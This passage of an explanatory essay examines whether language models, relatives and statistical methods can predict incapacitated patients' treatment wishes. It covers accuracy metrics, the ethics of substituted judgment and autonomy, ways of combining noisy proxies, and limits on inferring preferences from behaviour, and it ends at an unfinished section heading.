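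The researchers put each person's stances in chronological order. They gave nine language models the oldest 80%, about 16 per person on average, and asked them to predict the rest. They removed earlier stances that were almost identical to the ones being predicted. In one example, a man had disagreed that humans are God's main focus and agreed that people should rely more on logic than on faith. From these stances, one model predicted that he would reject the claim that only a God could explain the creation of the universe.

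Malone and colleagues scored the predictions with macro F1, which is not the same as accuracy. For "agree", F1 combines the share of the model's "agree" predictions that are right with the share of agreeing people it identifies. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "disagree". If 60% of people agree, always predicting "agree" is 60% accurate but has a macro F1 of 37.5%, because it never identifies anyone who disagrees. Random guessing has a macro F1 of about 50%.

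| Information the model received | Macro F1, average of nine models | Macro F1, best model (Phi-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind | 50.5% | 52.5% |
| Demographics | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Earlier stances | 56.5% | 62.0% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.5% |

Without personal information, the models did about as well as random guessing. Either kind of information helped, and providing both helped only a little more. These models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, so larger ones might make better use of this information.

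Demographics were most useful for predicting views on politics, religion and society, while earlier stances were more useful for sports, entertainment, cars and travel. In some categories, using both kinds of information made predictions worse than using only one. Malone and colleagues suggest that political and religious beliefs depend more on social identity, and tastes in sport or entertainment more on personal experience.

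However, their "demographics" included people's political and religious ideology. Someone who calls himself a libertarian or an agnostic has already stated an opinion, so it isn't surprising that this helps predict his views on politics or God. Age and sex alone might have been much less useful. Treatment preferences could resemble either kind of subject, since a patient may refuse a ventilator because of her religion or because she watched a friend die in intensive care.

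### Interviews and digital twins

An interview can reveal experiences that a list of opinions leaves out. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions as that person would, including much of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

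The headline result was 85%, but this is a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = the model's accuracy ÷ the person's retest agreement

The models matched about 69% of people's answers, and people matched about 81% of their own earlier answers, so the models' normalised accuracy was 69 ÷ 81, or 85%. Normalising allows for the variation in people's own answers, but it doesn't mean the models were right 85% of the time. The calculation also doesn't subtract what a predictor could get right without knowing the person, so the 85% isn't the share of possible improvement the models achieved. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers and guessing the most common answer is right 68% of the time, that guess also has a normalised accuracy of 85%.

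Accuracy can also exceed retest agreement. On questions with two answers, retest agreement of 80% allows accuracy of up to 89%, so a perfect predictor could have a normalised accuracy of 111%.

Park and colleagues included a more informative comparison, in which they gave the language model only demographic facts. Its normalised accuracy was about 71%, which means it got roughly 58% of answers right. The interviews therefore raised the share of right answers by about 11 percentage points. This is good evidence that the model learned something about individuals from the interviews, although some of what it learned may have been opinions that participants stated outright.

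Researchers now often call such simulations digital twins. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) built twins from extensive existing data about each person and compared them with the people they represented in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only about 0.2. Detailed personal data made the twins better at predicting how people differed, but did not substantially improve predictions of the exact answer a given person would choose.

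Accuracy can be high despite a correlation this low when most people give the same answer, as they did about the clot-dissolving drug in the Michigan stroke study. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers varied less than those of real people. Twins like these would tend to make patients seem more alike than they are, and would be least reliable for patients with unusual wishes.

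## Whether an accurate prediction is enough to decide for someone

Even if a model predicted patients' wishes better than their relatives do, it would still be an open question whether doctors should follow it. Shalowitz and colleagues raised this question in 2007 after testing a simple rule. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%.

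Until then, the main reasons for relying on families had seemed compatible: families deserve respect, deciding may comfort them, patients want them involved, and they know what the patient would choose. If a statistic predicts the patient's choice equally well, doctors have to ask whether it matters more which treatment the patient gets or who chooses it.

The argument for letting a prediction settle the decision has three premises:

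1. There is a fact about what the patient would choose if she could decide now.
2. A proxy can discover this fact often enough.
3. Acting on it respects her.

The second premise is empirical. So far, both relatives and models are right roughly seven times in ten. Whether that is often enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a predictor gives a 60% chance that a patient would refuse a ventilator, and that wrongly withholding it would be three times as bad as wrongly using it. The expected harm is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from withholding it and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from using it, so the doctors should use it even though she would probably refuse. They should withhold it only if the chance of refusal is above 75%. Someone has to judge how bad each mistake would be separately from the prediction, and the patient might have judged this differently than her doctors do.

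### Is there an answer to predict?

Scott Kim, who argued that unreliable preferences limit accuracy, also thinks that a sizable minority of people may have no preferences about future treatment. If a researcher asks them about a feeding tube, they will still say yes or no, but may work out the answer on the spot. This could explain why rewording a question so often changes people's answers. If a patient never had a view, a surrogate who fails to predict her answer has not overlooked anything about her.

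However, people who work out an answer on the spot don't necessarily answer at random. A woman who has never thought about feeding tubes may hate depending on others so much that she would refuse one however the doctor described it. A prediction that she would refuse would then be correct, even though she has never made the choice. If her answer would depend on the wording, a predictor can truthfully give only a probability, and her doctors would need another basis for the decision, such as her best interests or the judgment of someone she trusts.

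Even firm preferences may not determine what a patient would choose, because substituted judgment doesn't specify her state of mind when she decides. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen argue in *"What the patient would have decided"* (2007) that this makes the rule too vague to guide a surrogate. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* quotes a standard text that tells surrogates to ask what the patient would decide if she miraculously woke for a few moments. The mother in the earlier example might wake discouraged and refuse the ventilator, or wake determined and accept it. Her son can't settle which state of mind counts by knowing her better or by using a more accurate model.

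This vagueness often makes no difference. A Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions all her life would refuse one in any reasonable version of the imagined decision. But Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, propose using a predictor only if it is unclear both what the patient would want and which treatment would be best for her. Small changes to the imagined decision are most likely to change the answer in these cases.

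The proposed survey would describe more precisely how impaired the patient is, how burdensome the treatment would be, and how likely and lasting each outcome is. But respondents would still answer in whatever mood and state of health they were in that day, so the survey would not settle which version of the patient should decide.

The developers of a predictor have to decide what it should recommend when the treatment a patient would actually choose differs from the one that fits her deeper values. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, think it should recommend the treatment that fits her values. In their example, a patient refuses intravenous drugs because of a morbid fear of needles, and the predictor should not recommend withholding the drugs for that reason.

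This is a sensible view of what matters to the patient, but it makes accuracy harder to measure. In the usual tests, a predictor that ignored the fear of needles would score lower whenever a patient answered out of fear. Someone also has to decide which of a patient's reasons are fears and which are values, and a horror of living on machines could be either.

### When past and present wishes conflict

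Some patients can no longer make medical decisions but still enjoy their lives. In 1991, a medical student named Andrew Firlik described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who liked music, peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and mystery novels, though she kept losing her place in them. He thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a document while she was competent, refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. She now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Dworkin distinguished between her interest in pleasant experiences and her "critical" interest in having a life that is good as a whole by her own standards. Because she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, he thought the last view she formed still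 had authority, and that respecting her autonomy would mean withholding the antibiotics.

Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubted that most people care about the overall shape of their lives as much as Dworkin supposed. Someone who signs such a document may also know little about living with dementia, and won't be able to reconsider once she learns more. Dresser thought the law should protect the interests Margo has now, including her interest in continuing a life she enjoys.

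In the dialysis research, healthy people expected to feel much worse on dialysis than patients actually did, which supports Dresser's point about ignorance. That support would be weaker if Margo had nursed her own mother through dementia and knew what she was refusing. Dworkin and Dresser would then still disagree about whether to honor a well-informed refusal when doing so means a contented woman will die.

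They could also agree on every prediction. The competent Margo would refuse the antibiotics, while the present Margo, so far as she can want anything about her future, wants to carry on with her day. The doctors could predict both wishes perfectly and still not know which to follow. A model trained on what Margo wrote before her illness would predict only the earlier wish, so relying on it would mean adopting Dworkin's answer without having argued for it. Earp and colleagues say that doctors should also ask incapacitated patients about their current attitudes, which may be clues to their earlier preferences or deserve consideration in their own right.

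The conflict doesn't arise for the unconscious woman after her stroke, because she has no present wishes to set against her earlier ones.

### Statistics and the patient's own reasons

Following an accurate prediction of a patient's choice may still fail to respect the patient. The philosopher Stephen John objected in 2014 to predictions based on facts that the patient would not accept as reasons. He imagined Jane, an elderly, observant Catholic. Her age and religion may both help predict her choice, but she might consider only her religion a reason to accept or refuse treatment. A decision based partly on her age would then not fit her understanding of herself.

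Defenders of predictors reply that a fact can be evidence of what someone wants without being a reason to want it. If people born in the American Midwest refuse aggressive treatment more often, a model can use a patient's birthplace to predict her choice without anyone thinking that being born there justifies withholding treatment. They compare this to a game show in which you win a million dollars if your spouse correctly predicts your treatment choices. You would probably want your spouse to use any clue that worked.

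This shows that predicting from a statistic is not insulting in itself, but the comparison is incomplete because contestants care only about the prize, whereas some patients also care how their family reaches a decision about their life. Suppose that including a patient's birthplace would raise the chance of a correct prediction from 55% to 75%, but she had asked her family to ignore it. Using it would make her more likely to get the treatment she wanted, but it would go against her request. Most people would probably think a gain of 20 percentage points justifies that, but her request is still a reason not to use her birthplace.

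Another objection comes from a legal debate about "naked" statistical evidence. In one example, a blue bus kills a man in a town where one company owns 99% of the blue buses. Many legal scholars think a court should not hold the company liable on this figure alone, because it gives no information about what the company did. Similarly, if 90% of women like a particular patient would refuse a ventilator, that figure gives no information specific to her.

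However, a court presumes that the company is not liable and needs good evidence to overturn that presumption. Doctors often have no such presumption. They have to use the ventilator or withhold it, and ignoring the statistic would mean deciding with less evidence. If the patient has no relatives and left no documents, the statistic may be the only evidence they have. The objection is stronger for resuscitation, which hospitals usually provide unless they have clear evidence that the patient would refuse. A doctor who withheld it based only on the patient's demographic group would be overturning a presumption without evidence about the individual patient.

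A deeper objection applies even to a prediction based on the patient's own words. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes a dispute between Earp and colleagues and another critic, Annoni. Annoni argued that autonomy means directing one's own life, through acts such as signing a directive, and that correctly guessing someone's preference does not replace such an act. Earp and colleagues answered that a personalised predictor draws on what the patient said and did. Annoni replied that having an attitude, even a recorded one, is not the same as making a decision.

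If Annoni is right, a daughter's prediction does no more for her mother's autonomy than a model's prediction does. But there may be other reasons to give people what they would have wanted. A family might play a woman's favourite music at her funeral, although she never asked for it, because it suits the life she chose. A prediction can help a family or doctor treat someone in keeping with her values, even if she never made the decision herself.

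### Choosing someone to decide

A woman who names her daughter as her surrogate may want an accurate forecast, or she may want her daughter to make the decision. Um argues in *Autonomy, shared agency and prediction* that naming a surrogate means entrusting her with the decision, so following the daughter's choice respects the mother's autonomy in a way that following a predictor cannot. Kim similarly thinks that many people, perhaps most, express their autonomy as much by trusting their relatives' judgment as by controlling future decisions. If the mother delegated the decision, her daughter does not fail her merely by choosing a treatment the mother would not have chosen.

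This supports surrogates whom patients have named. It gives less support to a son whom state law appoints by default, although his mother might have named him if asked.

Patients may also trust their relatives because they overestimate how well those relatives know their wishes, as patients did in the study by Seckler and colleagues. People who want their family to decide often say it is because their family knows what they want, and in one survey only about 22% would put family involvement first if the family did not know their preferences. A mother who chooses her daughter because "she knows what I'd want" is asking for a prediction, and would have good reason to want her daughter to consult a reliable predictor. If she instead says "I trust her to do what's right," she is asking her daughter to use her own judgment.

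Some writers go further and argue that families have a right to decide regardless of what the patient wanted. This is hard to accept in full. Suppose a 30-year-old is unconscious after a car accident but would probably live another 50 years in good health after a short course of treatment. Doctors would not let the family refuse the treatment merely because the family preferred to.

Relatives can also protect a patient even if they predict her preferences badly. *Surrogate consent to non-beneficial research* describes surrogates as gatekeepers who stop society from neglecting the interests of people who can't consent to research. Surrogates could also protect patients from hospitals that want to save money. Five of the 26 surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* worried that someone might use a predictor to deny patients expensive care. A relative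 with the authority to object can resist such a denial.

A patient can delegate a decision to a surrogate and the hospital can still use a prediction, if the surrogate sees the prediction and then decides. The hospital could also treat the prediction as a default that she can reject. Only following the prediction over her objection would take the decision away from her. Earp and colleagues want relatives and doctors to remain responsible, and would let families decline to use a predictor unless the patient was known to want one. They suggest that disagreeing with the predictor could prompt a surrogate to explain her reasons and notice whether she is following her own wishes instead of the patient's.

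Some critics worry that a grieving family will find it hard to resist a definite answer from a machine. In the small experiment by Thiha and colleagues, surrogates seem to have often disregarded the model's predictions, but they were answering hypothetical questions. We don't know how families would respond at a real bedside.

### Are personalised predictors unhelpful or unnecessary?

Beatrice Marchegiani argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that basing a predictor on the patient's own messages and records only appears to answer the objection that predictors rely on group statistics. If the records contain statements that bear directly on the decision, people can read them and don't need the model. If they don't, the model relies on what people in general tend to say. Its prediction is then no more personal than a demographic predictor's, and it is misleading if the family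 believes it came from the patient.

Marchegiani illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash. With life support she might survive, but she would be paralysed and brain-damaged. Suppose that a month earlier, in a long and thoughtful exchange with a close friend, she wrote that she could imagine nothing worse than living like that. The original message would show her family when she said this, to whom and how seriously, but fine-tuning a model on her messages would lose that context.

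In another version, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that condemns withdrawing life support, and she often repeated its teaching. She recently told a friend she had doubts but hid them from her family. A fine-tuned model would probably reproduce the view she had expressed most often, even if she no longer held it.

Marchegiani instead proposes a "patient preference retriever", which would search the patient's records by meaning and return her exact words for and against the treatment, with dates and links to the originals. Her relatives and doctors would then judge what those words show. The retriever would expose private messages, including other people's, more directly than a prediction would. The quotations could also conflict and leave the family without an answer.

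The best reply is that records can contain evidence about a decision even if they never state it. A patient may have made hundreds of remarks about independence, illness and money without mentioning a ventilator. A model that has learned how such remarks relate to treatment choices could combine them in a way that a human reader couldn't. The small neural network in the kidney study did something similar with people's past choices.

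Marchegiani could answer that the link between the remarks and the choice still comes from other people. That is true, but when a son infers that his mother would refuse a ventilator because she hates depending on others, he also uses general knowledge of how people with that attitude choose. If using such knowledge makes a prediction impersonal, most of his predictions are impersonal too.

The retriever also leaves relatives with the hardest step, which is working out from the quotations what the patient would want. Reading the patient's own instructions did not help surrogates in the 2001 trial, so families might do better with a prediction, alone or alongside the quotations, than with quotations alone. Marchegiani accepts that how accurate a predictor can be without direct evidence is an empirical question, but thinks a predictor would need to be significantly more accurate than a retriever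 to justify being less transparent.

No test has compared how accurately personalised models and surrogates predict a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues suggest that accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve, and cite a study that used two-hour interviews to simulate people. But 85% was that study's normalised score, not the share of answers the models got right.

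Marchegiani's warning about misleading families is harder to answer. A family who reads "she would refuse" can't tell whether this reflects the patient or the average person. Developers could reduce the problem by running the model with and without her records and reporting both results. If it gives a 70% chance of refusal either way, the family knows that her records didn't change the prediction. The system could also show supporting passages. Earp and colleagues imagine a system that cites an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate, like his friend's father after a stroke. The family could check that the email was real, but not that the prediction depended on it.

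The records may also misrepresent the patient's preferences. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* doubts that developers could give the right weight to likes and reposts, and points out that social media algorithms can shape the preferences a model would then learn. Earp and colleagues reply that people also present themselves favourably when planning their care with a doctor. They would prefer patients to choose in advance which records a model may use.

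Ballantyne and Style, two commentators cited by Earp and colleagues, suggest using a predictor to draft an advance directive for someone who still has the capacity to correct and approve it. This would avoid much of the dispute, because approving the draft would be the kind of decision that Annoni thinks autonomy requires. The patient could also catch the model's mistakes. But she might approve the draft without much thought, and this approach would help only people willing to take part in planning.

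### What patients and surrogates say they want

Surveys seem to give conflicting answers about whether people care more about accuracy or about who decides.

| Who answered | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the largest survey about predictors | Using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate | 79% in favour, 15% against any use |
| 26 experienced surrogates | Who should decide whether and how to use a predictor | 24 said the surrogate |
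| Seriously ill patients in the SUPPORT study | Following their stated wish about resuscitation or letting family and doctor decide | 78% preferred family and doctor |
| 503 Michigan residents aged 50 or over | Letting a relative go against their stated wish about joining dementia research | 57–71% would give some or complete leeway |

Part of the conflict comes from how researchers summarise the answers. In the survey, 79% of patients favoured a predictor: 54% wanted their family to receive the prediction, 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and 7% wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected. The survey therefore shows strong support for accuracy, and also that 72% of patients wanted their family to be able to reject the prediction.

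The two studies also offered patients different choices. The survey about predictors asked patients to assume that the tool would improve accuracy. SUPPORT asked patients to choose between their own earlier statement and the judgment of people who would know more about the illness when the time came. A patient could, without contradiction, want her family to predict her wishes accurately and to set aside an instruction that no longer fits.

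People can also mean different things by "leeway". The Michigan figures come from *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2013), in which people considered four imagined studies, ranging from a spinal tap to experimental brain surgery that delivers a gene. Only 9% to 16% would give complete leeway, depending on the study. The others who favoured leeway chose "some", which could mean anything from ignoring an outdated wish to overruling a considered one.

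Of the people who wanted to join a study, 74–81% would let a relative keep them out of it, but only 36–43% of those who did not want to join would let a relative enrol them. They may have seen the leeway to overrule them mainly as protection. These results are hard to apply to life-sustaining treatment, where neither giving nor withholding it is obviously the safe choice.

People seem to support leeway even after thinking it through. Kim and colleagues assigned some participants to a day of expert talks and group discussion. Compared with a control group, these participants became slightly more willing to give leeway in three of the four studies, either that day or a month later.

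Patients and surrogates seem to disagree about who should choose how decisions are made. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites earlier research in which most patients preferred a more accurate procedure to one that caused their family less stress. The surrogates interviewed for the paper thought they should choose how to make the decision because they were responsible for it. Still, 21 of the 26 supported using a predictor if it improved accuracy. One said, "Two heads are better than one, my grandma always told me." Others hoped a predictor would make them feel less alone.

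The study's abstract says the other five all declined because they followed the patient's best interests, but its results section gives that reason for only two of them. The results also mention one who doubted that anyone could supply enough information about the patient and one who feared that algorithms discriminate. Several supporters thought a predictor would help other families but that they already knew what their own relative wanted. Their confidence may spare them some distress, but it is weak evidence that they are right. Clinicians at four urban hospitals referred the participants, so the study can't establish how common these views are among surrogates in general.

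Preferences about who decides also vary between countries. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a review of earlier studies, reports that most older Korean and Japanese adults preferred to delegate medical decisions to their family, while Western patients leaned more towards deciding for themselves or sharing the decision. Patients in one country might welcome a predictor as help for the family, while patients in another might feel that it intrudes on the family's role.

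Doctors can ask a particular patient what she wants while she can still answer. Kim and colleagues recommend asking people both what they would choose and how much leeway they would give. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* suggests that a patient and her surrogate discuss whether to use a predictor if one becomes available, and whether the surrogate should follow the patient's likely choice, her best interests or the surrogate's own judgment. If they can't agree, the patient can consider naming someone else.

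## What can be inferred from several imperfect proxies

The doctors treating the woman with the stroke may hear from her daughter and sister as well as her son, and a model could supply a probability. Each proxy is a noisy signal, related to what she wants but often wrong. Several can be much more informative than one, but only if they don't all go wrong in the same cases.

### Three relatives instead of one

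Suppose three relatives are each right 68% of the time, the average in the 2006 review, and their errors are independent, so one relative's mistake doesn't make the others more likely to be mistaken. All three would be right 31% of the time (0.68³), and exactly two would be right 44% of the time (3 × 0.68² × 0.32). A majority vote would therefore be right 76% of the time. With five relatives, it would be right 81% of the time.

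If the relatives always make the same mistakes, their three votes contain no more information than one, and the majority is still right only 68% of the time. If they give identical answers in half of all cases and err independently in the rest, the majority is right 72% of the time.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than asking one person. If a daughter is right 80% of the time and two cousins are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, the majority is right 74% of the time. The family would do better to follow the daughter even when both cousins disagree with her.

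Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, recruited 64 families in Switzerland, with 253 members, and picked one person from each at random to play the patient. The patient imagined eight health states, each with three life-threatening complications, and decided whether to accept treatment in each of the 24 resulting scenarios. In one, the patient was in a persistent vegetative state and developed pneumonia, which doctors could treat with antibiotics. The other family members, about three per family, separately predicted the patient's answers. After a break, they discussed the scenarios and had to agree on an answer to each.

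| Who predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One family member picked at random | 67% |
| The surrogate chosen by the patient | 68% |
| The relative the law would appoint | 70% |
| The family, after a discussion | 71% |
| The family, by majority vote | 72% |

The family decisions were not substantially more accurate than a single surrogate's. If three relatives who were each right 67% of the time had made independent errors, a majority vote would have been right about 75% of the time. The comparison is rough because the families varied in size.

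Even the 72% depends on how the researchers broke ties, which occurred in 17% of the votes. They expected families to lean towards treatment, so they counted every tie as a refusal. In a note, Frey and colleagues give the accuracy of voting as 71% under this rule and 64% if ties counted as accepting treatment. Breaking ties by coin toss would give the average of the two, 67.5%, which is about what a single relative achieved. The same note gives the share of treatment decisions as 50% under the first rule and 81% under the second. Changing the outcome of 17% of the votes can't produce a 31-point difference, so at least one figure in the note must be wrong.

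The families tended to predict that patients would want treatment. Across all the methods, predictions were about 85% accurate in the scenarios where most patients wanted treatment, 70% where most refused it, and 60% where patients were divided. If every relative shares this bias, a vote among them won't remove it. Relatives may also make the same mistakes because they remember the same few remarks or project their own wishes, which are likely to be similar.

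Discussion can help when one relative knows something important that the others don't, but only if she mentions it. Pooling may have helped a little in the hardest cases, where patients were divided. In those scenarios, only the families who discussed or voted did reliably better than chance at predicting which patients wanted treatment.

A different kind of proxy may add more information than another relative would, because its errors are less likely to match the family's. Frey and colleagues suggest telling families what most patients choose in a similar situation, so that the families can notice if they are leaning too far towards treatment.

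Families may also have other reasons to decide together. Frey and colleagues asked 618 mostly young adults online, and 50 people recruited in retirement homes, to rank six ways of making the decision. Both groups ranked a surrogate chosen by the patient first, the two forms of family decision next, and a statistical prediction last.

### Correcting the estimate for a group

A hospital choosing a default treatment might want to know what share of its incapacitated patients would accept it, rather than what one patient would choose. If proxies say yes for 55% of them, the true share could still be very different, because the proxies' answers may be biased. Hanada and Futami (2026) point out in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that a larger sample generally does not remove this kind of bias, and that a majority vote among raters may not remove it either.

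A calibration sample can correct the estimate. It consists of people who can speak for themselves, so researchers can compare their answers with those of their proxies. Suppose the proxies detect 75% of true yeses and 60% of true noes. The correction is

true share = (proxies' yes rate + share of noes detected − 1) ÷ (share of yeses detected + share of noes detected − 1)

which gives (0.55 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.75 + 0.60 − 1), or 43%. The reasoning is simple. These proxies would say yes for 40% of people if nobody wanted the treatment, and for 75% if everyone did. The observed 55% is 15 points of the way along that 35-point range.

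With 700 patients, the numbers would be as follows.

| | Patient wants treatment | Patient doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy says yes | 225 | 160 | 385 |
| Proxy says no | 75 | 240 | 315 |
| Total | 300 | 400 | 700 |

The correction changes the majority answer, since most proxies say yes but most patients would refuse. It helps much less in predicting what any one patient wants. Of the 385 patients whose proxy says yes, only 225 (58%) want the treatment, compared with 24% of those whose proxy says no. The hospital could therefore know that 43% of its patients want the treatment and still have little idea which ones. Surveying more patients would make the 43% more precise but would barely change the 58%.

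Asking more proxies about the same patient can help if their errors are independent. If three proxies with independent errors all say yes, the chance that the patient wants the treatment rises to 83%. If they split two to one in favour, it is only 52%. If the proxies' errors are identical, three yeses leave the chance at 58%.

Even the group estimate takes a lot of data. Dividing by 0.35 nearly triples any error in the proxies' yes rate, and the two detection rates are also estimates, which adds more error. With 1,000 patients and a calibration sample of 200, split evenly between people who want the treatment and people who don't, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points. With 10,000 patients and a calibration sample of 2,000, it would be about seven points.

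The correction also assumes that proxies detect true yeses and true noes at the same rates for people who can speak and people who can't, though the two groups may differ in how often they want the treatment. Suppose stress causes relatives of incapacitated patients to detect only 65% of true yeses instead of 75%. The same 55% yes rate would then mean that 60% of patients want the treatment, not 43%. Data from the incapacitated patients alone would not be enough to detect this error.

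A more cautious approach is to assume only minimum detection rates. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, work out what can then be inferred. They study language models that sort text into categories, but the same mathematics applies to proxies. If proxies detect at least 75% of true yeses and at least 60% of true noes, and say yes for 55% of people, the true share of yeses lies between 25% and 73%. It would be 25% if the proxies detected every yes, and 73% if they detected every no. This range is too wide for the hospital to know what most of its patients want.

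### Estimating errors without known answers

Researchers don't always have a calibration sample. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate raters' error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They were concerned with errors in patients' medical records. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* demonstrates the method on anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health.

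The method uses how often raters agree with each other. Suppose a spouse, an adult child and a doctor each predict the same yes-or-no choice for many patients, and each kind of proxy is as accurate for patients who say yes as for those who say no. Spouses and children agree 62% of the time, spouses and doctors 56%, and children and doctors 54%. Spouses agree with the other two most often, which suggests that spouses are the most accurate.

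If the errors are independent, we can calculate each group's accuracy exactly without seeing any patient's answers. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.24 for spouses and children, 0.12 for spouses and doctors, and 0.08 for children and doctors. For spouses, we multiply the two numbers that involve them, divide by the third and take the square root, which gives √(0.24 × 0.12 ÷ 0.08) = 0.6. Their accuracy is (1 + 0.6) ÷ 2, or 80%. The same calculation gives 70% for children and 60% for doctors.

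Dawid and Skene's procedure is more general, because it allows a rater to be better at recognising some answers than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out its two alternating steps, which are the second and third below:

1. Give each case a provisional answer, such as the majority's.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates as if the provisional answers were correct.
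3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer in each case, which gives more weight to reliable raters.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

When the correct yes-or-no answers are unknown, estimating raters' error rates and the true share of yeses generally takes at least three raters. With three raters, the frequencies of the eight possible answer patterns provide seven independent numbers, enough for the seven unknowns: two error rates for each rater and the true share of yeses. Two raters provide only three numbers for five unknowns. Hanada and Futami show that two raters are enough if researchers can divide the cases into two groups with different true shares of yeses, provided the raters' error rates are the same in both.

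Researchers also have to assume that the raters are better than chance, because the data would look exactly the same if every true answer were the opposite and every rater were wrong as often as we think they are right.

The most fragile assumption is that the raters' errors are independent once we know the true answer. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that this essentially requires errors to come from pure mistakes or inattention, rather than from a systematic bias related to what the raters are judging. The assumption fails if relatives all lean towards treatment, rather than just ticking the wrong box by mistake.

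When raters share a bias, they agree more often, and the method overestimates their accuracy because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. If three relatives are each right 68% of the time but always give the same answer, the estimate of their accuracy is 100%. If they give the same answer in half of all cases and err independently in the rest, the calculation above puts their accuracy at 88%. The results from the Swiss families suggest that relatives often share errors, so this method would probably overestimate how well they know the patient.

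Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they compare diagnostic tests without a perfect test to check them against. Two tests may make the same errors because they measure the same substance in the blood, or all the tests may miss mild cases. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns that ignoring shared errors can bias estimates of the tests' accuracy and of how common the disease is. Newer models can allow for these errors, but researchers need to know which tests share them.

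Chen and colleagues prove that if the raters' errors could be related in any way, we can't infer anything from their answers alone about the share of people who want the treatment. Whatever pattern of answers we observe, the raters might answer in that same pattern both for people who want the treatment and for people who don't. The true share could then be anything from 0% to 100%, however many raters there are. Only outside evidence about the raters' accuracy can narrow the range.

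### Separating wishes from mistakes

So far, a prediction has counted as correct if it matches what the person says she wants. But when a patient refuses treatment out of a morbid fear of needles, some people would rather follow her deeper values than her refusal. On that view, her choice is a proxy for her values, and someone has to separate the behaviour that reflects what she wants from her mistakes in pursuing it.

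Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observing behaviour can't settle this, however much of it we see. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer watches what people do and infers a reward function, a numerical score for how much they want each outcome. They divide a person into a reward function R and a "planner" p. The planner turns wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's skills, biases and false beliefs, so that

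behaviour = p(R)

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is almost trivial, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

For example, if the mother in the earlier example always refuses life support, at least three explanations fit:

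- She wants to avoid machines and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants to be kept alive by machines and always does the opposite of what she wants.
- She doesn't want anything, and refuses out of habit.

The paper's main result is that simplicity doesn't single out the first explanation, though most people would choose it and might defend it as the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the wants and the planner is enough to turn the first explanation into the second, so the two are about the same length. An explanation in which the person wants nothing requires little more than a description of her behaviour, so it is close to the shortest possible.

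A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the explanation longer, but they offer this part as a conjecture.

They also give an example in which the competing explanations are both believable. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only an unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. These opposite wishes lead to the same choice. Knowing how Alice reached her decision would help us tell them apart, if we could interpret the steps in her reasoning correctly.

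One objection is that this kind of argument would also rule out discovering the laws of physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and someone could invent absurd combinations that fit all the evidence, such as a law that lists everything that happens. Yet we still think physicists can discover laws by preferring simple ones. A sensible account of a person could also be very complicated and still be the shortest explanation of her behaviour.

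The second point is a fair criticism of the conjecture, but the result about reversed wants doesn't depend on the conjecture. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, answers the comparison with physics. We can use either of two physical theories if they will always make the same predictions, but two accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behaviour and still differ about what we should do for her. All three explanations predict that the mother will refuse the ventilator, but under the second, giving her what she wants would mean using it.

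The result therefore matters when someone wants to infer what a patient really values from what she would choose, but it doesn't limit how well a surrogate or model can predict that choice.

### Assumptions that make inference possible

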